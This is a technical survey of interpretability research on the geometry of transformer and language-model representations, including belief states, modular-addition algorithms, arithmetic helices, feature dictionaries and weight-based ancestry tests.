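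A transformer can solve a task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that does this on the XOR task. Linear belief geometry is therefore not identifiable from a transformer's input-output function, and the experiments provide evidence about what training tends to produce. They don't establish how trained transformers arrive at the beliefs, and Shai and colleagues state that they did not test for a circuit that performs Bayesian updating.

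### How attention reaches the belief

The update rule calculates each belief from the previous one. A recurrent network could follow this rule directly by keeping the belief in its state. A transformer instead processes all positions in parallel, and attention can only add up contributions from earlier positions.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do within this limit and checked it on one-layer transformers. For Mess3, attention computes approximately

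$$r = \pi + \sum_{n \ge 0} (1 - 3x)^n\,(b_n - \pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, $b_n$ is the belief based only on the token $n$ places back, and $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Each token adds a separate correction to the starting belief, and the correction is smaller for tokens further back.

In one of the versions studied, $x$ is 0.15 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the sum is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while Bayes' rule gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The results differ because the effect of B depends on the observer's earlier beliefs under Bayes' rule, but not in the sum.

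The activations after attention therefore form a different fractal from the one that Bayes' rule predicts. The feed-forward block then bends it into approximately the right shape. The theory also predicts that the attention proportions should fall by a factor of $1 - 3x$ with each step back, whatever the tokens are, and they did so in the trained models.

If $x$ is above 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, so a token one step back is evidence against the process still being in the state that token indicates. The factor $1 - 3x$ is then negative, but attention proportions can't be, so one head shouldn't be enough. Single-head transformers did have incomplete belief geometry and worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both. The two heads wrote in opposite directions, one for even distances and the other for odd ones.

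This account is evidence about process because it predicts intermediate activations, attention patterns and the effect of changing the architecture. But it is narrower than the result about beliefs. It covers only Mess3 and one layer, and the formula fits best when each state emits its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues also leave open exactly how the feed-forward block bends the fractal. Shai and colleagues cite later work reporting that recurrent networks trained on the same processes also represent the belief geometry. Since those networks don't have to add up separate corrections, finding the triangle in a network's activations doesn't establish which steps produced it.

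### Several hidden processes at once

Tracking a joint belief about many things takes a lot of space. Suppose an observer gives one yes-or-no fact a probability of 0.8 and another 0.6. If the facts are independent given everything she has seen, the four joint probabilities are products of the individual probabilities (0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08), so she can keep only the two original numbers without losing information. If the facts are correlated, those two numbers don't determine the joint probabilities.

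In the preprint *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several independent processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in total, so a token's identity did not show that it had parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$.

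The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. A joint representation would have needed 135. The main model had a width of 120, too small for the full joint belief, but models of width 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the outcome. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, and rotating the stream would not change the angles between them.

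They then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so her beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed near ten dimensions when there was little noise, but slowly expanded when there was more. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separate representations even when these make predictions worse. Their main measure is variance, though, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can represent something important with very little variance. Directions that encode the correlations could therefore be present earlier than the number of dimensions suggests.

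### Clock and pizza

In the belief experiments, theory specifies a quantity that the model should track. In modular addition, researchers agree on what a network initially represents and on the final answer, but disagree about the steps in between. The task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and keep the remainder after division by $p$, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1.

Trained networks often place the numbers on a circle, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$:

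$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa).$$

Nanda and colleagues described a way to add numbers in this form, now known as the clock algorithm. It adds the two angles using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The logit for each candidate answer $c$ is $\cos w(a + b - c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. To compute this, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do.

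Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that needs no such multiplication. The network averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The average lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees, and their average is at 15 degrees. The numbers 4 and 9 also add up to 1, and their average is at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. All pairs with the same answer therefore fall in two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. The network can double the angle with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The logit becomes

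$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre whatever their sum is. For example, 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have different answers but the same average. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$.

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed and uniform, both trained with $p = 59$. Both had circular embeddings, so that geometry could not separate them. Three other measurements did:

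- In the pizza algorithm, the logits depend on the two embeddings only through their sum, so both have the same gradient. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
- The pizza logit of the correct answer depends on $a - b$, and the clock logit does not. The spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by the overall spread, was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
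- When they kept just one circle of the embeddings, the accuracy of the fixed-attention model fell to zero at particular differences $a - b$. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

They concluded that the fixed-attention model uses the pizza algorithm and the other model uses the clock algorithm. Varying the amount of attention between that of the two models produced a fairly sharp transition between the two patterns. Both models answer every question correctly, but their logits differ, so in the terminology used here they compute different functions. The case therefore isn't an example of two processes computing the same function, although people sometimes cite it as one.

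Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those models use for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues checked that the feed-forward block doubles the angle by running it on all inputs, which left open how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the answer in the weights. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle, and its effect on the logits has almost exactly twice that angle. The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

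$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

In effect, each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. This description let Yip and colleagues put a useful limit on the block's error without testing every pair of numbers. They also explained why the logits of some pizza models look more like clock logits: these models use additional circles at twice the main frequency, which correct the errors for pairs on opposite sides of the main circle. Inferring a model's algorithm from its logit patterns can therefore give the wrong answer.

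McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each value of $k$ narrows the answer to a set of candidates instead of giving an exact remainder, and combining several values leaves one candidate. The number of values of $k$ that networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$, as this account predicts.

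A later preprint with most of the same authors goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, claim that the clock algorithm doesn't occur in practice at all. They start from an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to $\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi')$. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

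$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

All the neurons with the same $k$ then depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, which forms the pizza disc. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions here. Neither the disc nor the torus is the single circle that the clock algorithm requires.

To test this, they downloaded one clock model and one pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group of neurons they examined, and the points formed the same disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points formed the torus.

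This is good evidence against the clock account of that model. If its attention layer had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle, and they don't. The disc is weaker evidence that the two models use the same algorithm, because sharing it at one stage doesn't by itself explain why the gradients were so different (0.99 and 0.33), and two networks can process the same disc in different ways. Geometry can rule out a process that requires a different shape, but it can confirm one only if no rival process would produce the same shape. Whether the models use "one algorithm" also depends on how much detail the description must include.

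### From small models to large ones

We have better reason to extend these results about what a model tracks than those about how it computes it. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its state contains all the information the past provides about the future. They call the implication for transformers much less obvious, and large language models are not perfect predictors. Even among tiny networks trained on modular addition, changing the attention changes the computational steps. Some pretrained language models also use circular representations for arithmetic, but they may not follow the same steps as these small networks.

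The 2024 experiments were also far smaller in scale than natural language, using processes with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Nobody can calculate the true belief states for natural language, which would have far more dimensions than the residual stream. A large model would have to compress them, and one way is to keep a separate belief about each underlying process. The 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-120b could hold a joint belief about at most seven three-state processes, or separate beliefs about 1,440. In a 2026 preprint, Shai and colleagues call it plausible that larger models compress beliefs this way, but their experiments used only small networks and artificial data.

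In the preprint *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a randomly chosen source, such as one of several biased dice. In the middle layers, each die had its own vector, and the activation was close to a weighted average of these vectors. The weights approximated the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the dice. If the rolls so far made one of two dice three times as likely as the other, the more likely die's vector would have a weight of about 0.75. For dice that had not occurred in training, a model trained on enough different dice used nearly perpendicular directions that encoded statistics of the rolls.

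They report similar geometry in 12 pretrained models. In one of these, a chat-style model, the weights changed as evidence accumulated, much as Bayesian probabilities would. But the pattern did not hold in small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. The source and the last few tokens are enough to predict the next token in the dice task and in similar tasks where the pattern held, but no fixed number of recent tokens is enough in the bracket task. Computer code and ordinary prose also contain long-range nesting, so we can infer little from the dice results about how a language model handles it.

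## Geometric structures in pretrained language models, and whether the models use them

Researchers who study pretrained models usually find a regular shape in the activations first and then test whether the model uses it, which is the reverse of the approach in the belief-state experiments. Most of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

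### Three versions of the linear representation hypothesis

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in two new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and that the papers use it for quite different claims.

The oldest claim is that pairs of words with the same relation are separated by roughly the same offset between their vectors. In some models, for example, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is close to the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man", so adding this offset to the vector for a masculine word gives roughly the vector for its feminine counterpart. With GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, this method solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

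Another claim is that a linear probe can read a property from an activation. Nanda and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Their probes were right 99% of the time when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, but only 62% to 75% of the time when they had to tell black pieces from white ones. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but the conversion is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. A linear probe may therefore fail just because the researcher chose the wrong description of the property.

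The broadest version treats the whole activation as a sum of features,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength for this input. There can be more features than coordinates, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. For the same reason, it means little that two concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and colleagues, who found the same pattern for random concepts.

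A model can satisfy one of these claims and not another. Suppose two masculine words have the activations $(0,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and their feminine counterparts have $(1,5)$ and $(1,-2)$. The first coordinate gives the gender perfectly, but the offsets, $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$, point in nearly opposite directions. The causal inner product connects offsets, probes and steering vectors, but its theorems cover only the final layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list why this happens as an open problem.

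They also question whether the hypothesis is testable in its usual form. A single counterexample would refute the claim that all features are directions, but no evidence could refute the weaker claim that some are. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error for each claim. The hypothesis can then hold for some features of a model and not others. For example, Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in training text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which rarely do.

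### Circles and curves

In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, so this contradicts the idea that each feature has a single direction. The days can still be linearly readable, because if they are the corners of a heptagon, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. Csordás and colleagues found a harder case in recurrent networks, which encoded a token's position by the magnitude of a vector, so the positions formed nested layers like an onion's.

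Gurnee and colleagues described a more elaborate structure in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, also from 2025. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The task requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits. They found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, which means that any short piece of it looks like a line. The bending keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, whereas a straight line of the same overall extent would crowd them together.

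Attention heads then compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version, the count $c$ lies at the angle $\omega c$ on a circle and the width $k$ lies at $\omega k$. If a head's query and key matrices rotate one circle against the other by $\omega\delta$, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - c - \delta)\big),$$

which is largest when $\delta$ characters remain. Several heads with different values of $\delta$ together estimate the remaining space. Later layers represent this space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the activations. Few other studies of geometry in a large model get this close to a full sequence of steps.

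### Reading, changing and explaining

When researchers say that a model uses a geometric structure, they may have shown only that a property can be read from it. They may also have shown that changing the structure changes the output, and they may have identified the steps that connect the two.

Suppose a network copies its input $x$ into two hidden units and computes its output from the first. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from either unit, but only changes to the first affect the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish between claims about how a representation forms, which probes can support, and claims about how the model uses it, which require interventions. An intervention still doesn't reveal the steps the network takes to compute its output. If the output is $x^2$, setting the first unit to 3 produces 9 whether the network multiplies or looks the answer up in a table.

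Interventions can also mislead. Suppose one hidden unit carries $x$ but has no effect on the output, while another is always zero on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed. A researcher takes an activation of $(2,0)$ from one input and copies its component along the diagonal direction into the activation $(0,0)$ from another, which becomes $(1,1)$. This activates the second unit and changes the output, even though that unit carries no information about $x$ on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues called this a subspace illusion. Comparing the chosen direction with random ones doesn't rule it out.

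### A helix and two pathways for addition

Addition is a good test because everyone agrees on the right answer and on several ways to reach it. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number $a$ approximately as a linear image of

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

with several periods $T$, namely 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the points form a helix. For $T = 10$, the numbers 36 and 46 have the same angle because they end in the same digit, while the linear part separates them by size.

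Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm described in the previous section. In this version, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, feed-forward blocks turn them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert this helix into logits. As evidence, they found that points from the fitted helix reproduced much of the effect of the activations they replaced. They did not work out how the feed-forward blocks combine the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes one addition algorithm from another.

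In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute built from sparse features. They then built attribution graphs, which trace how these features contribute to one another and to the output for a single prompt. For "36+59=", the graph contained two main parallel pathways. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit from 6 and 9. If the first pathway narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

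When the researchers asked the model how it had obtained 95, its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The explanation is also text generated by the model, and the training data contain many descriptions of carrying, so there's no reason to expect the explanation to match the steps behind the answer. The graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original, and it takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers therefore treated graphs as hypotheses and tested them by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

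### Testing 108 arithmetic concepts

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested one kind of shape. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined 108 concepts from two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models, including the sum, the carry and the individual digits. They read the activations at the equals sign in five layers and prepared them in three ways. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preparation is a "cell", and for each cell they asked four questions.

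The concept was readable in 89% of the cells without preprocessing. But the directions for different concepts overlapped heavily. Depending on the model and task, between 78% and 91% of pairs were closer together than chance would explain.

Next they asked which of six named shapes fits best. In all 338 comparisons with a strongly supported winner, the winner was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles with different periods). This doesn't rule out Kantamneni and Tegmark's original account, because their helix had several periods and the helix among the six candidates had only one.

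The third question was whether the shape belongs to the concept or comes from a related one. In $23 \times 17$, the last digit of the answer is 1 because $3 \times 7 = 21$. Directions that represent the 21 therefore also separate last digits. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts and refitted the shapes. They called a shape "owned" if this strengthened the evidence for it over a smooth curve, and "inherited" otherwise. Only 19% of 1,330 shapes were owned.

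This percentage depends on the rule. The last digit is a function of the partial product 21, so each digit's average activation is an average over activations for partial products. Removing the partial-product directions therefore removes the digit's directions too. Kumar and colleagues expected the last digit to count as inherited, and it did in all 30 of its cells. A model could compute the last digit in a separate step and still fail this test. Even so, a high probe score is not enough to show that a concept has its own shape.

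Finally, they removed the directions that the shape occupies, which lowered the accuracy of the output by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Removing every direction that the probe had found lowered it by 12.6 points. The shapes use at most five dimensions and the probes a median of nine, so much of the effect comes from a small subspace. Owned shapes met the threshold for a causal effect about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42%). Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests.

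The low total partly reflects strict thresholds, and the cells aren't independent, because the same concept appears at several layers. The 46 successes cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. Even when a cell passes every test, we learn only that some directions have a particular shape and affect the answer, not how the model computes with them. Moving an activation along the shape would test more directly than removing the directions whether the order of numbers on a ribbon matters.

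### Whether these accounts describe one process

The helix and the two pathways may describe similar processes. The helix's component with period 10 encodes the last digit, while its linear component and the component with period 100 together encode the approximate size. Researchers could therefore find a helix by fitting curves and two pathways by tracing features in the same model. Other accounts may be compatible in the same way. Kumar and colleagues list reports of Fourier features, circles for each decimal digit, a straight line of numbers, and a collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 applies a simple rule and also responds to one region of a circle with period 10.

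The mechanisms described by the helix and the graph could still differ in important steps. Adding angles with a trigonometric identity works for any pair of numbers, whereas a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is an entry in a lookup table, though both give a last digit of 5 for such a pair. The helix and the graph also come from different models, and outside researchers can't inspect the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence supports the view that addition in these models relies on several parallel contributions, but it doesn't establish that all the models use the same process.

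Even when a task is cyclic, finding a circle in a model's representations doesn't establish that the model uses it. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama reasons about months and other cyclic concepts, and their conclusion is the title of their 2026 paper, *Arithmetic in the wild: Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts*. A model can place the months on a circle and still find the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8 and then converting 14 to February.

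### Clear geometry with little effect

A layer with very clear geometry may respond only weakly to interventions. Cacioli's March 2026 preprint, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied how six models represent numbers on either side of 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. If a model represented only size, the distance between its representations of two numbers should depend on the difference between their logarithms. Adding a fixed distance for pairs on opposite sides of 10 made this prediction fit better at every middle layer tested, in all six models. The improvement was larger at 100 and absent around 15, where the number of digits stays the same. It was also absent between cold and hot temperatures, which suggests that the format of the numbers causes the effect.

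Cacioli then tested in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether this boundary affects decisions about which of two numbers is larger. He trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the others and pushed activations along the probe's direction. He measured confidence as the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, and this difference averaged about 8.

| Layer | Change in confidence, boundary direction | Change in confidence, random directions |
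|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The boundary was clearest in the middle and later layers, where pushing along it changed confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The push increased confidence at layer 5 and decreased it at layer 8. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that performs the computation.

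The experiment could exaggerate this contrast because the length of each push was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe that separates two groups by one unit needs weights of length about 1 if the groups are a distance of 1 apart, but only about 0.1 if they are 10 apart. A push as long as the weight vector would cover the whole gap in the first case and 1% of it in the second. Layers where the groups are far apart therefore get a much smaller push relative to the gap. The random pushes had the same lengths, and their effect fell by a factor of about 4 or 5 between layers 5 and 16, while the effect of the boundary direction fell by a factor of about 35. The length of the push may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it.

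### Late layers and the predicted token

Late layers matter a great deal for other properties. In the February preprint *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "Four months from May is". Shifting the activation of an input word from one month, or one number of months, towards another affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the activation of the last token towards the average for prompts with a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

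They then changed only the direction of an activation or only its length. In the late layers, changing the direction of the last token's activation shifted the prediction, while changing its length had no such effect at any layer. This is partly because these models normalize the final vector, so a change of length just before that step can't affect the output. The finding about direction is more informative, but it comes from one kind of task and doesn't establish how the earlier layers calculate the month.

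In the early layers, adding a full offset to an input word's vector worked, but replacing only the vector's direction did not. This is another reason to be careful with cosines, which ignore length. They could be a reasonable summary of what a late layer is about to predict but a poor summary of what an early layer passes on.

In Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, the evidence comes only from observing activations. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 models, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe position on the surface where the activations lie. One of their methods compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, most of the volume near a point lies far from it, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If $r_1$ and $r_2$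 are the two distances, the dimension is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

An average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. Most of the estimates were between 5 and 37, although the activations had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

On multiple-choice questions, the dimension of the feed-forward outputs typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. The peak often came near the layer where the correct answer first became readable, though Joshi and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. The dimension at the last layer was a poor guide to accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy disappeared among models that performed better than the baseline. Each dimension was estimated from activations at one token, over one set of similarly worded prompts, so a low estimate doesn't mean that the model has only a few dimensions to compute with.

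### Training a model towards a geometry

Further training can also change the geometry. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, a preprint from June, had models play a game in which each of four nonsense words requires the response "left" or "right". Occasionally, all the correct responses switch without warning. A player who has only memorized the pairs must relearn each one, while a player who has inferred the hidden rule can switch all four after one mistake.

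The models switched in this way less often than people did. In sessions where the models did switch, the activations for the two rules were separated in nearly the same direction whatever the word. Zeng and Wang then trained models with an extra term that rewarded this arrangement in the higher layers, and the share of sessions with successful inference rose by a factor of 2.7. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across sessions. But training changes many weights and may have created a new way to solve the task, so the result doesn't establish that the original models used the same geometry when they succeeded.

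### Why dictionaries of features are not unique

The attribution graphs, like the methods in many other studies, depend on a list of features. A common way to get such a list is to train a sparse autoencoder, whose learned directions $d_i$ form a dictionary. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of each activation and penalizes using many directions at once, but it doesn't guarantee that only one dictionary will do well.

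Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ for red things, $(0,1)$ for round things and $(1,1)$ for red round things. A dictionary with two directions, "red" and "round", needs both to describe the third activation. Adding a third direction, "red and round", lets the dictionary describe every activation with a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, but this doesn't show that the model treats red round things as a separate concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives evidence that dictionaries do combine concepts this way in practice. Larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones lacked, and a feature in one dictionary could often be broken down into several more general ones.

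Even at a fixed dictionary size, a curved feature can be divided into directions in more than one equally good way. If activations lie evenly around a circle, a dictionary might cover it with eight directions, one every 45 degrees. Rotating all eight by 20 degrees gives an equally good dictionary that shares no direction with the first. Both dictionaries span the same plane, so the data support the plane better than any individual direction.

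In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations, with the same settings but different random starting values. When two autoencoders each learned about 131,000 features from a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. They found similar effects in other models and layers, although some training methods gave more stable features than others. They recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

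Song and colleagues argued in the same year that the problem is smaller with well-chosen methods. After matching features across separate runs, they found an average similarity of about 0.80, where 1 means identical. The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different dictionaries and measures. Even a perfectly stable dictionary wouldn't show which features the model uses. A training method that always produced one feature for "red and round" instead of separate features for "red" and "round" would give the same dictionary every time, whether or not the model itself combines them.

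Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid some of this ambiguity by not interpreting individual directions. Their method divides the activations into thousands of regions and describes each region by its centre and a ten-dimensional subspace of variation around it:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ span the subspace, and $z$ gives the position within it. The model fits equally well if the columns of $W_k$ are rotated among themselves, so the data can support an interpretation only of the subspace, not of individual columns. In tests on two language models, moving activations towards region centres usually steered the generated text better than sparse-autoencoder features did.

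The regions still depend on the researcher's choices. When the number of regions increased, most regions in Gemma-2-2B became narrow and covered single words or word patterns, while most in Llama-3.1-8B stayed broad and covered topics. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the two models organize their activations differently. The comparison supports this, but it also shows that the number of regions affects what counts as a concept. Good steering doesn't show which division of the space is right, because several divisions could allow it.

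### Reading hidden layers as words

Another way to interpret a hidden layer is to translate its activations into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers: it takes an activation from a middle layer, normalizes it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Joshi and colleagues used it to find the layer at which the correct answer becomes readable.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, a July preprint, describe the geometry behind such readings. The unembedding matrix divides the space of final activations into cells, one for each token that can have the highest logit. If $u_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and there is no added constant, the cell of token $j$ contains the activations $h$ for which

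$$\left\|h - \tfrac{1}{2}u_j\right\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\|u_j\|^2$$

is smaller than for any other token. Expanding the square gives $\|h\|^2 - u_j \cdot h$, so the smallest value always belongs to the largest logit. With token vectors of $(2,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the activation $(1, 0.75)$ is closer to the first centre, $(1,0)$, than to the second, $(0,2)$. The second token still has the higher logit, 3 against 2, because its longer vector enlarges its cell.

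Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells or a union of several, and they use the sizes of the correction terms to find hierarchies, such as "dog" within "animal". The function the model computes determines which cell contains a final activation, because that depends only on which token is most probable. The function doesn't determine the hierarchy, because adding the same vector to every token vector changes the centres and correction terms but leaves the probabilities the same.

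The interpretation is more disputed for hidden layers. A logit-lens reading shows which token the model would predict if the later layers were removed, but those layers may use the activation for something else. Belrose and colleagues responded in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. It predicts the output more accurately, but its readings may reflect what usually follows from an activation rather than how later layers use it. Ma and Wolfinger propose an alternative that needs no training. It carries the last layer's cells back through the earlier layers, and they describe the result as the exact concept that a hidden vector encodes.

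"Exact" here assumes that concepts are defined by output tokens. The number of characters in a line affects where Claude 3.5 Haiku puts a line break, but the curve that represents this number doesn't correspond to a word, so even an accurately computed list of words can't show it. A word that can be read from inside the model also need not determine the answer. In one of Ma and Wolfinger's tests, misleading information in the prompt interfered with a factual answer, but their method still recovered the correct token from inside the model.

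## What weights show about a model's training and computation

A model's weights are the same for every input and carry traces of the training that produced them. Researchers can therefore examine them for facts about the model's history, and perhaps about its computation, without knowing which inputs to try. Activations show only what the model does with the inputs researchers chose. If a behaviour appears only after a secret phrase, researchers who study activations will miss it unless someone enters the phrase.

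### Whether two models share an ancestor

Many public models are modified copies of others. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documentation of which model, if any, they were derived from.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began training from separately drawn random weights. If so, the models count as independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned to copy the other's outputs.

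The test works because the neurons in a feed-forward block have no natural order. Random initialization and the usual training rules treat them all alike, so every ordering of a trained model's neurons was equally likely. If two models are independent, neuron 17 of one is no more likely to resemble neuron 17 of the other than any other neuron in that block. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps its parent's order. The researcher measures how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffles one model's neurons 99 times and measures again each time. If the models are independent, the original order has a probability of exactly 1% of giving the highest similarity of the 100.

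A faster version pairs each neuron with a similar one in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering. Combining the results from all layers can give much smaller p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent.)

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The p-values were negligible for all 69, including pairs with a model that had been trained from its parent's weights on 750 billion further tokens. Researchers set the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the test wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs as related.

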